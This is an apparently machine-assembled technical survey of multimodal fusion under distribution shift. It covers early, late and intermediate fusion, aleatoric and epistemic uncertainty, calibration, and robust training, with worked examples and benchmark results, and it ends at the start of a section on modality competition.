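# Making Multimodal Models Reliable Under Distribution Shift: Fusion, Per-Modality Uncertainty and Robust Training

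## Modalities, fusion and distribution shift

A multimodal machine-learning model makes one prediction from several kinds of input, such as pictures, sound, text or sensor readings. Each kind of input is called a modality and has its own source and statistics. Some speech systems combine a microphone with a camera pointed at the speaker's lips, and many self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and laser ranging. Engineers add modalities partly to improve accuracy and partly because the model may still be able to rely on one sensor if another fails. Whether this backup works depends on how the model behaves under distribution shift, which is any difference between its training data and the data it receives in use.

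A robot's scene classifier, for example, may identify the kind of room in front of the robot from two modalities, a colour picture and a depth map (an image whose pixels record distance instead of colour). The picture provides appearance and texture, while the depth map provides the edges of objects and the layout of the space. Ferreri, Bucci and Tommasi (2021), in *Multi-Modal RGB-D Scene Recognition Across Domains*, studied such classifiers on ten kinds of room, including kitchens, offices and classrooms.

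### Encoders and fusion

Write one input as $x = (x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(M)})$, where $M$ is the number of modalities, and its correct label as $y$. In the scene classifier $M = 2$, with $x^{(1)}$ the colour picture and $x^{(2)}$ the depth map. An encoder $\phi_m$, usually a neural network, turns the raw input of modality $m$ into a vector of numbers called features. A fusion function $h$ combines the vectors, and a final layer $g$ turns the result into a score for each label:

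$$f(x) = g\big(h(\phi_1(x^{(1)}), \dots, \phi_M(x^{(M)}))\big).$$

The simplest choice of $h$ is concatenation, which joins the feature vectors end to end. This is a form of feature-level fusion, which combines the modalities before the model makes any prediction. The term also covers combining the raw inputs, for instance by adding depth to an image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. In that case the encoders leave their inputs unchanged and $g$ does all the processing.

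Late fusion makes a separate prediction $f^m$ from each modality and combines the predictions afterwards. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, write it as a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w^m f^m(x^{(m)}).$$

Fusion is static if the weights $w^m$ are constants and dynamic if they are functions $w^m(x)$ of the input. Suppose the colour branch gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and the depth branch gives it 0.3, with the remaining probability on "office" in each case. Equal weights yield 0.6 for "kitchen", so that is the answer. If the picture is badly lit, a dynamic rule might cut the colour weight to 0.2, which lowers "kitchen" to 0.42 and changes the answer to "office". Feature-level fusion can also be dynamic, for example through attention, which computes weights from the features themselves.

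Dynamic fusion needs a good estimate of which modality to trust. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) points out that existing estimates misjudge quality when noise is very low or very high, and that training can leave a model relying on one modality regardless of its quality. In these cases, dynamic weights may perform worse than fixed ones.

Authors use "early fusion" for two different things. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models for cancer data, it means merging raw or barely processed inputs, and joining the outputs of encoders is called intermediate fusion. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) treats "early fusion" and "feature-level fusion" as synonyms. Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021), in *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, use "early fusion" for both data-level and feature-level fusion. "Hybrid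 fusion" is also ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues use it for a shared hidden representation, whereas in the cancer evaluation it means fusion at more than one stage. So a finding that early fusion is fragile may be about stacked pixels in one paper and encoded features in another. Feature-level fusion, as defined above, covers both, while "early fusion" is narrower and suits only combination at or near the raw input.

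Ordinary training sets the model's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the encoders, the fusion function and the final layer, by empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $N$ training examples, it looks for

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. If the training data come from several domains, meaning sets gathered under common conditions such as one kitchen or one hospital, ERM simply pools them. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, use it in this form as the baseline for more specialised methods.

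The loss in the formula depends only on the combined prediction, so training can reduce it without making every encoder useful. This allows modality competition, in which joint training learns the easier modality and neglects the rest. The formula also averages over the training data, so rare conditions have little effect on it and unseen conditions have none. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces this average with the worst case over a set of distributions.

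### Five kinds of shift

Let $P_s(x, y)$ be the distribution of inputs and labels in training and $P_t(x, y)$ the distribution in deployment. Distribution shift means that the two differ. This definition is too vague to act on, so the table separates five ways they can differ for the scene classifier.

| Shift | Example | Correct label for the same scene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption of one modality | The camera lens goes out of focus | Unchanged |
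| Absence of a modality | The depth sensor loses power | Unchanged, though the picture alone may not settle it |
| New domain | A different camera model in different buildings | Unchanged |
| Changed relation between modalities | The depth map lags behind the picture as the robot turns | Unchanged if the label belongs to the current picture, otherwise ambiguous |
| Changed relation between input and label | The owner starts to file office kitchens under "kitchen" | Changed |

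Corruption is the easiest kind of shift to reproduce in a laboratory. Dong and colleagues add wind noise to the audio of video clips, or defocus blur to the picture, and measure how much accuracy drops. Corruption often varies from one input to the next. The survey *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ordinary camera paired with a thermal one. In low light or against the light, the ordinary image becomes less informative than the thermal image.

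Modalities are often missing in medicine. The same survey notes that some patients being examined for Alzheimer's disease refuse PET scans because they are expensive and spinal fluid tests because they are unpleasant. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) treats a missing modality as a discrete shift, since each modality is either present or absent. With $M$ modalities there are $2^M - 1$ non-empty combinations, so the number grows quickly, from 3 for two modalities to 31 for five. A missing scan changes the prediction problem even though it does not change the patient's disease, because the best guess from $x^{(1)}$ alone generally differs from the best guess from $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ together.

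A new domain can reduce accuracy in every modality at once, even when no sensor is faulty. Ferreri and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, separately on colour images and depth maps from a Kinect v2 depth camera. On held-out images from the same camera, the colour model was right 77.09% of the time and the depth model 72.09%. On images from another camera, the Asus Xtion, accuracy fell to 51.90% for colour and 42.07% for depth. The two cameras measure distance differently, one by timing light and the other by projecting an infrared pattern. Some of the rooms also differed, so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to the change of camera.

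The joint distribution of two modalities, $P(x^{(1)}, x^{(2)})$, can change while $P(x^{(1)})$ and $P(x^{(2)})$ stay the same, so a check that inspects one modality at a time will miss the shift. The 2024 survey calls the resulting mismatches cross-modal noise. Its examples are objects that appear in different positions in a colour and a thermal image, and social media captions unrelated to the picture. Models can also exploit accidental links between two sensors, which is a subtler problem. *Additive Causal Construction for Transferable and Reconfigurable Cross-System Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that features built on such links are likely to become unstable when the sensors' joint behaviour changes.

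The last row of the table is the only one in which $P(y \mid x)$ changes, meaning that the correct answer for an identical input is different. Ferreri and colleagues deliberately made such a change when they merged the class "office kitchen" into "kitchen" to get more images per class. A model trained on the old labels would misclassify the office kitchen images under the new ones, however good its sensors, and only new labels or new instructions could correct it.

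In a milder and more common form, the link between the label and only *part* of the input changes. In visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture, certain types of question tend to have certain answers, so a model can score well by guessing from the question. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) includes a dataset, VQA-CP, where this shortcut fails even though the full pair of picture and question keeps its correct answer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. The distribution $P(x^c \mid y)$ stays the same from training to test, while $P(x^s \mid y)$ changes.

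A robust model should change its output when a change in the input changes the correct answer, and keep it the same otherwise. Two other datasets used by Huang and colleagues illustrate this. One removes objects that are irrelevant to the question, which leaves the answer unchanged, and the other removes relevant objects, which changes it. The rule that connects inputs to answers is the same in both.

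### Noise, ignorance and calibration

A scene classifier that gives "kitchen" and "office" even odds may do so for two reasons. The picture may be so dark that nobody could tell. Or the picture may be clear but come from a kind of building that was not in the training data. Researchers call uncertainty due to noise in the input aleatoric, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives the standard decomposition, which in slightly simplified notation reads

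$$\underbrace{H(Y \mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y \mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J; Y \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $Y$ is the label being predicted, and $J$ is the unknown fact that determines how labels depend on inputs. The entropy $H$ is zero when the label is certain and $\log 2$ when two labels are equally likely. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing $J$ would reduce the uncertainty about the label. In the dark picture, knowing $J$ would not help, so the whole $\log 2$ is aleatoric. In the unfamiliar building, it would make the label certain, so the whole $\log 2$ is epistemic.

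Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young proves that this definition conflicts with the formula, using an example of distribution shift. All training inputs have $X = 0$, where the labels are coin flips that carry no information about $J$. The test input has $X = 1$, where the label equals $J$. The epistemic term stays at $\log 2$ after a million more examples at $X = 0$ but drops to zero after a single example at $X = 1$. By the same reasoning, more daylight pictures may not reduce a robot's epistemic uncertainty at night.

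The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has other critics. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given it too many meanings. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes schools of thought that disagree about whether the error of a model too simple for its task is aleatoric or epistemic. The split is still useful as a rough division between noise and ignorance, because noise calls for a better sensor reading and ignorance calls for data from somewhere new.

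Neither kind of uncertainty is directly visible in a model's output. What the model reports is its confidence, the probability it assigns to its top label. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines a model as calibrated when confidence matches actual accuracy, and adds that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Take 200 test pictures. On 100 of them the classifier reports a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right; on the other 100 it reports 0.6 and gets 60 right. It is calibrated on the second group and overconfident on the first. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

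$$\tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.7 - 0.9| + \tfrac{100}{200}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.10.$$

A model's calibration depends on the data it is measured on. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) warns that a model may be well calibrated after training but become miscalibrated when conditions change. Calibration also describes averages, so a calibrated model can still be poor at identifying which inputs it will get wrong.

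### Why more modalities should help, and when they do not

Using several modalities can help because they carry redundant or complementary information. Redundant modalities carry the same information by different routes. Michelsanti, Tan and colleagues (2020) observe in *An Overview of Deep-Learning-Based Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement and Separation* that background noise does not affect the view of a speaker's lips. If two sensors fail independently, each on 10% of inputs, both fail on only 1%. Complementary modalities carry different information, which can raise accuracy even when every modality is working properly. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2023) on NYU Depth V2, a dataset of indoor scenes, accuracy was 63.30% with colour alone, 62.65% with depth alone, 69.14% with late fusion and 70.30% with concatenated features. Under heavy noise, the concatenated model fell to 53.20%,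 still well above the 45.46% for colour alone.

One reason a second modality can fail to help, or do harm, is that the sensors may not fail independently. Rain hits both the lens and the microphone, and if both sensors fail for the same reason, the joint failure rate in the example above can be as high as 10%. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) tests models on corruptions, such as rain, wind and snow, that affect sound and picture together. On clips from the VGGSound dataset, the accuracy of CAV-MAE, a strong audio-visual model, fell from 65.50% to an average of 35.54% across fifteen corruptions at the highest severity. This result does not show how much of the drop comes from the shared cause and how much from the amount of damage.

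Fusion can also hurt performance when one modality works well alone. Zhang and colleagues tested models on MVSA, a set of social-media posts with pictures. On clean data, a text-only model reached 75.61%, while concatenating text and image features gave 65.59%. This was close to the image-only model's 64.12%, which suggests that the fused model made little use of the text. On a set of food pictures with descriptions, concatenation did better than text alone on clean data (88.20% against 86.46%), worse under moderate noise (61.10% against 67.38%) and better again under heavy noise (49.86% against 43.88%), so more noise did not consistently favour fewer inputs. Michelsanti and colleagues report a related problem in speech work, where one modality tends to dominate under concatenation and is not necessarily the more reliable one.

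Adding a third modality does not reliably improve accuracy either. Dong and colleagues trained ERM models to recognise actions from video and sound, then added optical flow, a record of motion between frames. Accuracy on unseen kitchens rose from 59.78% to 63.02%. But it fell from 68.93% to 67.89% on HAC, a dataset in which humans, animals and cartoon figures perform the actions and models are tested on a type of performer absent from their training. When the unseen performers were human, most of the methods tested did better without sound.

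## Choosing where to combine the modalities

On MVSA, a dataset of social-media posts, the model that joined text and image features did about ten points worse than text alone. The level of fusion is one possible cause. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists 76.88% for plain late fusion on the same dataset, slightly better than text alone. But on the indoor scenes of NYU Depth V2, concatenated features beat late fusion by about one point. The level of fusion determines how far damage to one modality spreads through the model, and it limits which relations between modalities the model can learn.

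### How damage to one modality spreads

Suppose a scene classifier joins the features of a picture, $\phi_1$, and a depth map, $\phi_2$, and passes them to a layer of hidden units. Each unit computes

$$u = \max(0,\; a^\top \phi_1 + b^\top \phi_2 + c),$$

with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ that training has fitted to the training conditions. Noise in the depth map changes $\phi_2$ to $\phi_2 + \delta$, which moves the sum inside the unit by $b^\top\delta$. Take a unit where the picture contributes 1 and the depth map normally contributes about 0, so that the output is 1. If noise pushes the depth contribution to −3, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. The picture is as clean as before, but this unit no longer carries any information about it. Stacking the raw inputs moves the problem to the first layer, where noise mixes with even the simplest features of the clean modality. Under late fusion the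 picture's branch computes exactly what it would have computed anyway, and the damage enters only at the final sum.

That can still be enough to ruin the prediction. Let $s$ be a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, which sensors A and B each measure with independent noise of variance $v_A$ and $v_B$. A linear predictor $w_A x_A + w_B x_B$ has expected squared error

$$E = (1 - w_A - w_B)^2 + w_A^2 v_A + w_B^2 v_B.$$

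The first term is the error from the part of the signal that the predictor misses, and the other two are the error from sensor noise. With $v_A = v_B = 0.5$ in training, the best weights are 0.4 each and the error is $0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.20$. If the noise variance of sensor B rises to 8 after training and the weights stay the same, the error becomes $0.04 + 0.08 + 1.28 = 1.40$.

| Predictor, with B's noise variance at 8 | Weight on A | Weight on B | Squared error |
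| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights from training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Always answer zero | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sensor A alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Weights refitted to the new noise | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The fixed weights do worse than sensor A alone once B's noise variance passes 1.33, less than three times its training value. Past 5.5, they do worse than ignoring both sensors. Refitting the weights recovers nearly all the lost performance, but it improves on sensor A alone by only about 0.01, so a crude rule that switches B off would give most of the benefit.

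The trained weights give a smaller error when sensor B outputs zero for every input (0.44) than when B has heavy noise (1.40). A model that works with a missing modality may therefore still fail when the modality is present but corrupted.

Late fusion with fixed weights fails in the same way. Separate training gives the predictors $0.67x_A$ and $0.67x_B$. Adding them with weights of 0.6 gives each sensor a total weight of 0.4, as before, and the error under heavy noise is again 1.40. A plain average gives each sensor a total weight of 0.33 and has an error of 1.06, still worse than always predicting zero. In this example the fixed weights cause the failure, and the level of fusion makes no difference. The level can matter in a nonlinear model, where noise can erase clean information before the final sum.

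Clean data may not determine a fusion model's weights. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) studies a target $y = c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + c_3 z_3$, where source 1 supplies $z_1$ and $z_3$, and source 2 supplies $z_2$ and $z_3$. A model can give $z_3$ a weight of $g_1$ from source 1 and $g_2$ from source 2, and its error on clean data is zero whenever $g_1 + g_2 = c_3$. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on everything that source $m$ supplies then adds $(c_m^2 + g_m^2)\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error. Let $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and $c_3 = 10$. If $g_1 = 1$ and $g_2 = 9$, noise adds $2\sigma^2$ when it is in source 1 and $82\sigma^2$ when it is in source 2. With an even split, noise adds $26\sigma^2$ whichever source it is in. Both models have zero error on clean data, so testing on clean data would not reveal the difference in robustness.

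Gong and colleagues prove a guarantee for late fusion that depends on the same quantities. Let the margin $\xi_m$ be the gap between modality $m$'s score for the correct class and its score for the closest competitor, and let $\tau_m$ be the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-modality model classifies an input correctly, the smallest change that can alter the answer has size

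$$R \ge \frac{\sum_m w_m \xi_m}{\sqrt{\sum_m w_m^2 \tau_m^2}}.$$

If one modality has a margin of 4 and a sensitivity of 1, putting all the weight on it gives a guaranteed radius of 4. Moving half the weight to a second modality with a margin of 1 and a sensitivity of 5 reduces the guaranteed radius to 0.98. The true radius may be larger, but this bound does not support the idea that late fusion is safe regardless of its weights.

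### What late fusion gives up

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing only one input leaves both labels equally likely, so the best predictor from either input alone always outputs 0.5. Any weighted average of these two predictions is also 0.5, even with dynamic weights. A model that processes both inputs together can compute the label exactly as $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$.

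Training the two branches jointly does not remove this limit if the final score is still a sum $s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2)$, positive for label 1 and negative for label 0. To classify all four cases correctly, the scores for (0,0) and (1,1) would have to be negative and those for (0,1) and (1,0) positive. But each pair of scores has the same total, $s_1(0) + s_1(1) + s_2(0) + s_2(1)$, which cannot be both negative and positive, so at least one case is misclassified.

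The same argument applies to concatenation followed by a single linear layer, because $W[\phi_1; \phi_2] = W_1\phi_1 + W_2\phi_2$ is a sum of separate scores. Feature-level fusion has an advantage on such problems only if the model multiplies features or applies a nonlinear layer after joining them.

*The More, the Merrier* (Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues, 2025) reports a related failure in retrieval, where a model has to find the item that matches a query. The test uses three binary vectors, and the model has to find the second from the first and third. The third is the exclusive-or of the other two with probability $\hat p$, and otherwise a copy of the first. Training that aligned the modalities two at a time stayed at chance, about 3%. ConFu, the paper's own method, and the earlier Symile both model joint interactions and solved the task. GRAM and TRIANGLE also align all three modalities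 at once but stayed below 15%, so a joint training objective does not guarantee success.

Few practical tasks are pure exclusive-or problems, and late fusion usually seems to perform only slightly worse on them than feature-level fusion. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* collects paired results in which feature-level fusion leads late fusion by 85.57% to 83.83% on Arabic rumours, 91.39% to 90.32% on Persian video and 95.35% to 91.23% on Urdu sentiment. On Bengali memes, where the joke or insult often depends on picture and caption together, an intermediate design reached 79.04%, against 75.83% for early and 74.80% for late fusion. The largest gap in the survey favours separate processing, which reached 93.32% in a study of emotion recognition in Javanese, against 71.15% for joint processing. The survey attributes this difference to noise in one channel.

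### Two older experiments with opposite results

Barnum, Talukder and Yue (2020), in *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning*, found that earlier fusion was more robust to noise. They paired images of handwritten digits with recordings of the same digits read aloud, and added white noise to both. They fixed some of a network's weights at zero to control whether sound and image were combined in the first layer, in the second, or just before the final fully connected layers. In the main comparison, they trained every model with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 for sound and 0.25 for images, then varied both ratios at test time.

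Fusion in the first layer matched or beat fusion before the fully connected layers at every noise level. It also beat fusion in the second layer, except when the sound was much noisier than in training. First-layer fusion performed especially well when the sound was cleaner than in training. All three models used feature-level fusion, so the experiment does not test averaging separate predictions.

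Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, reached the opposite conclusion for malicious changes. They made a small change to one input, chosen to cause as much error as possible, and left the others clean. One comparison used UCF-101, a dataset of short clips of human actions, and treated two to five frames of a clip as separate inputs. The early-fusion model stitched the frames into one large image, while the late-fusion model processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs.

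| Frames, one of them altered | Early fusion, clean | Early fusion, altered | Late fusion, clean | Late fusion, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

Late fusion held up far better, and it gained much more from extra clean frames. But frames from one clip are nearly identical, which is the ideal case for averaging. Yang and colleagues also compared two models on MOSI, a set of film-review videos with sentiment labels. With the sound altered, a transformer that mixed sound, video and text from the start scored 15.9%, against 56.92% for a model they call late fusion. With only two classes, 56.92% is not far above guessing. They also report identical figures for the "late" model and for concatenated features under altered sound and video,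 so this too appears to compare two kinds of feature-level fusion.

Late fusion lost almost all of its advantage in the main experiment, which used three real modalities (pictures, motion and sound). The task was to name the verb for an action in EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of first-person cooking videos.

| Verb accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens | Clean | Pictures altered | Motion altered | Sound altered |
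| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concatenated features | 59.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Averaged predictions | 56.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Odd-one-out fusion, trained on altered inputs | 61.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Model without the altered modality | – | 55.8% | 50.0% | 53.9% |

The last row shows that the two clean modalities held enough information for a good answer, but neither standard model could use it. Averaging preserved more of the ranking than concatenation did, keeping the correct verb among its top five answers 48% to 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 25%.

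Averaging probably failed at the top of the ranking because Yang and colleagues averaged raw scores, which have no upper limit. If two clean modalities each score the right verb 4 points above a wrong one, and the altered modality scores the wrong verb 20 points above the right one, the wrong verb gets the higher average. Averaging probabilities would limit the altered modality's effect. If the clean modalities each give the right verb a probability of 0.9 and the altered one gives it 0, the average is still 0.6. This only helps if the clean modalities are confident and correct.

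Odd-one-out fusion, Yang and colleagues' own method, works at the feature level. An extra network compares the features of the three modalities and outputs the probability that each modality is the inconsistent one, plus the probability that all three are consistent. The fusion layer has one sub-network for each of these four cases. Three sub-networks each leave out a different modality, and the fourth uses all three. The layer weights their outputs by the four probabilities and adds them up. Training on altered inputs updates only the new parts and leaves the encoders unchanged.

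The method depends on redundancy between the modalities. On KITTI, a driving dataset whose inputs are a colour image and two kinds of depth map, the extra network identified the altered input 93.5% to 98.2% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens, whose modalities overlap less, the range was 73.4% to 88.6%.

### Does noise in training explain the conflict?

Barnum and colleagues trained with noise in both modalities, so even the first layer could adapt to it. The early-fusion model on UCF-101 was trained only on clean frames. This difference in training could explain why early fusion did well in their study and badly on UCF-101.

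On EPIC-Kitchens, Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Kim and Ghosh's method, which concatenates the features and adds a linear network, and trained it on altered inputs. It reached 20.4% to 25.4% on verbs, while plain concatenation without this training scored close to zero. The two models combine features in much the same way, so most of the gain probably came from the training data.

An underwater experiment suggests the same for ordinary image degradation. In *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, Alam (2026) combined features from frozen camera and sonar encoders through a gate, a small network that sets each modality's share. Alam used five levels of image quality, from clean to extremely degraded, with dimmer light, colour loss, murky water and blur, and left the sonar unchanged. A gate trained on all five levels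 raised the sonar's share from 14.2% on clean pictures to 41.3% on the worst ones. On the worst pictures, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 0.6152, against 0.4610 for the camera alone. It also held up better under severe degradation than fusion trained only on clean data. But the test used the same degradation levels as the training, so the result does not show that the gate would respond correctly to a new kind of damage.

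Exposure to noise in training also ties a model to that particular mix of noise. Barnum and colleagues trained 16 models with different combinations of noise in sound and picture. Models trained on fairly clear pictures and noisy sound relied mainly on the pictures, and models relied more on sound as the training pictures got noisier and the sound clearer. Likewise, the best weights in the two-sensor example depend on the noise variances in training.

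Still, exposure cannot be the whole explanation. In Barnum and colleagues' tests, first-layer fusion matched or beat fusion before the fully connected layers even at noise levels outside the training range. The type of damage also differed, because Barnum and colleagues used random white noise, whereas Yang and colleagues calculated their changes to make the model fail. A direct test would train first-layer fusion, later feature-level fusion and averaged predictions on the same data, each with and without noise, and then expose all of them to familiar and unfamiliar damage. Neither study did this, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

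### Designs between early and late fusion

Intermediate designs let the modalities interact while keeping most of their processing separate. A transformer represents an input as a set of vectors called tokens, which exchange information through attention. It can connect the modalities through bottleneck tokens, a few extra tokens that both modalities share. Each modality's own tokens attend only to one another and to these shared tokens. In each layer, each modality updates its own copy of the shared tokens, and the model averages the two copies and passes the result to the next layer. With 200 tokens per modality, full attention compares $400^2 = 160{,}000$ pairs. With four shared tokens, the number falls to $2 \times 204^2 = 83{,}232$, and all information exchanged between the modalities must pass through those four. This limits how much noise can cross, but it does not ensure that the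 information that crosses is reliable.

Per-layer integration gives the combined information a stream of its own. Clinger (2026), in *MSNN-LINet*, applies it to colour pictures and depth maps. At layer $l$, the network filters the two modalities separately to get $d_1 = W_1 * x_1$ and $d_2 = W_2 * x_2$, where $*$ is convolution. It then updates a third stream,

$$h_l = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{BN}(V_1 * d_1 + V_2 * d_2 + V_{\text{prev}} * h_{l-1})\big),$$

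where BN rescales the values and ReLU sets negative ones to zero. The colour and depth streams continue from $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone, so noise in one cannot change the features of the other. It can still enter $h$ at every layer, and the final classifier uses only $h$.

Clinger trained the models below from scratch on two sets of indoor scenes. The figures are accuracies averaged over classes. Early fusion here means adding depth as a fourth image channel.

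| Model | SUN RGB-D | NYU Depth V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour alone | 36.0% | 40.4% |
| Depth alone | 37.4% | 40.2% |
| Early fusion | 39.7% | 44.8% |
| Late fusion | 41.7% | 49.3% |
| LINet | 43.5% | 50.1% |
| LINet with modality dropout | 45.2% | 50.8% |

LINet has 15.3 million parameters, compared with 12.6 million for late fusion and 6.6 million for early fusion, so its size may account for some of its accuracy gain. Its two streams also became dependent on each other, despite having separate filters. When only one stream received input on SUN RGB-D, accuracy fell to 15.0% for colour and 14.4% for depth, less than half of what separate networks achieved. Modality dropout, which blanks whole modalities at random during training, raised the single-stream figures to 33.7% and 35.7%. These tests removed a modality cleanly, which did much less damage than noise in the two-sensor example.

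*Countering Multi-modal Representation Collapse through Rank-targeted Fusion* (2025) tests the effect of noise on a module that combines colour and depth tokens to predict a person's next action. The module aims to keep the features varying in many directions, since features that collapse into a few directions carry less information. When the depth input was noisy, performance stayed stable with the module but dropped substantially without it. This is another example of making a feature-level model depend less on a noisy modality without moving the fusion to the end of the model.

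A hybrid can also keep complete single-modality predictors next to a joint one:

$$f(x) = w_0 f^{\text{joint}}(x) + w_1 f^1(x^{(1)}) + w_2 f^2(x^{(2)}).$$

On the exclusive-or problem, $f^{\text{joint}}$ supplies the answer. If $x^{(2)}$ fails, the model can set $w_0$ and $w_2$ to zero and use only $f^1$. But with fixed weights the damaged terms stay in the sum, so the benefit depends on detecting the failure.

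### Comparisons under noise since 2025

Gong and colleagues compare late fusion with what they call latent fusion, which combines modalities in a shared feature space. They use the MVSA posts, adding noise to the images and blanking out text. Among the latent methods, Deep CCA trains the encoders to produce correlated features, while LFM and SUFA align features partly by contrasting matching and non-matching examples. The noise levels are experimental settings, and 10 is the heaviest.

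| Method on MVSA | No noise | Noise level 5 | Noise level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep CCA (latent) | 76.49% | 63.58% | 53.94% |
| LFM (latent) | 77.26% | 66.47% | 57.80% |
| SUFA (latent) | 78.18% | 71.40% | 59.11% |
| Plain late fusion | 76.88% | 63.46% | 55.16% |
| Late fusion with negative learning | 79.50% | 74.03% | 63.01% |

Plain late fusion scored below both LFM and SUFA at every noise level. Gong and colleagues present their method's lead as evidence for late fusion, but the lead comes from negative learning, an extra training step. For each training example, negative learning picks the stronger modality, meaning the one with the higher probability for the correct class and the larger margin, and uses that modality's probabilities for the wrong classes as a target for the weaker one. The weaker modality learns which answers to rule out without copying the stronger one's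 confidence in the right answer. At the heaviest noise level, negative learning added 7.85 points to late fusion, and the dynamic weights of a method called QMF added 6.12.

A result on IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations with emotion labels, has a similar problem. In *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026), noise in the audio features quickly reduced the accuracy of early fusion and attention-based fusion. A model that estimates the evidence from each modality before combining it still reached 71.2% at the heaviest noise. That model uses late fusion, but it also gives audio less weight as the audio becomes more uncertain, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of late fusion from that of dynamic weighting.

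The level of fusion can make very little difference on clean data when models are trained without special measures. *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation* (Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues, 2026) used a camera, laser ranging and GPS to predict which of 64 radio beams a base station should point at a moving vehicle. Stacking the inputs gave 49% accuracy, separate encoders with joined features, which the authors call late fusion, gave 48%, and the camera alone gave 47%. The model with separate encoders stayed robust to sensor failures when each encoder had its own training loss and sensors were randomly removed or degraded during training. The same architecture degraded substantially without these additions.

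### When each choice fits

Feature-level fusion is the better choice when the answer depends on a combination of modalities, as when a caption changes the meaning of a picture. It needs enough paired examples to learn such combinations, and training data that include the kinds of damage expected in use. Stacking raw inputs also requires a common format. To stack GPS with images, Hosseini and colleagues had to draw the vehicle's position as a single bright cell on a map of 150 by 150 cells. But stacking takes less compute to run. Their stacked model had 390,000 parameters, compared with 837,000 for the one with separate encoders.

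Late fusion suits tasks where each modality can predict well alone and the modalities make different mistakes. *Multimodal EEG-IMU Fusion for Motor Assessment* (2026) describes one such task, in which models recognise physical exercises from brain activity (EEG) and a wrist motion sensor. The EEG model confused seated exercises with similar movements, such as side bends and twists with a medicine ball, while the motion model had trouble distinguishing exercises that barely move the wrist, such as cycling, from others. Combining the two models' predicted probabilities with logistic regression gave 98.68% accuracy and raised accuracy on the hardest exercise from about 87% to 96.76%. Replacing the logistic regression with a more flexible neural network gave a slightly lower overall accuracy of 97.01%, possibly because the network had little data to learn from.

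Late fusion also makes it easy to leave out a missing modality and to trace an error to one predictor, and it can reduce the computation needed to train against worst-case distributions. If the main risk is a sensor that keeps sending bad data, the step that combines the predictions also needs weights that adjust to the damage, or at least a limit on how far one modality can change the result.

Intermediate designs are worth their extra parameters when a task needs interactions between modalities but each modality must also work alone. LINet's results suggest that the architecture achieves this only if training includes inputs with a modality missing. When inputs may be corrupted after deployment in ways unlike anything in training, it is safer to keep a tested single-modality predictor beside the joint model, with a rule for switching to it.

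## Training so that every modality is learned and none is indispensable

Modality dropout made LINet, the network with separate colour and depth streams, much better at coping with a missing stream. Its architecture did not change, so much of the original weakness came from how it was trained. Joint training can leave one encoder nearly untrained, so that the model depends on the other, or it can fit the encoders to work only as a pair, so that the model depends on both.

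### How one modality stops the others from learning

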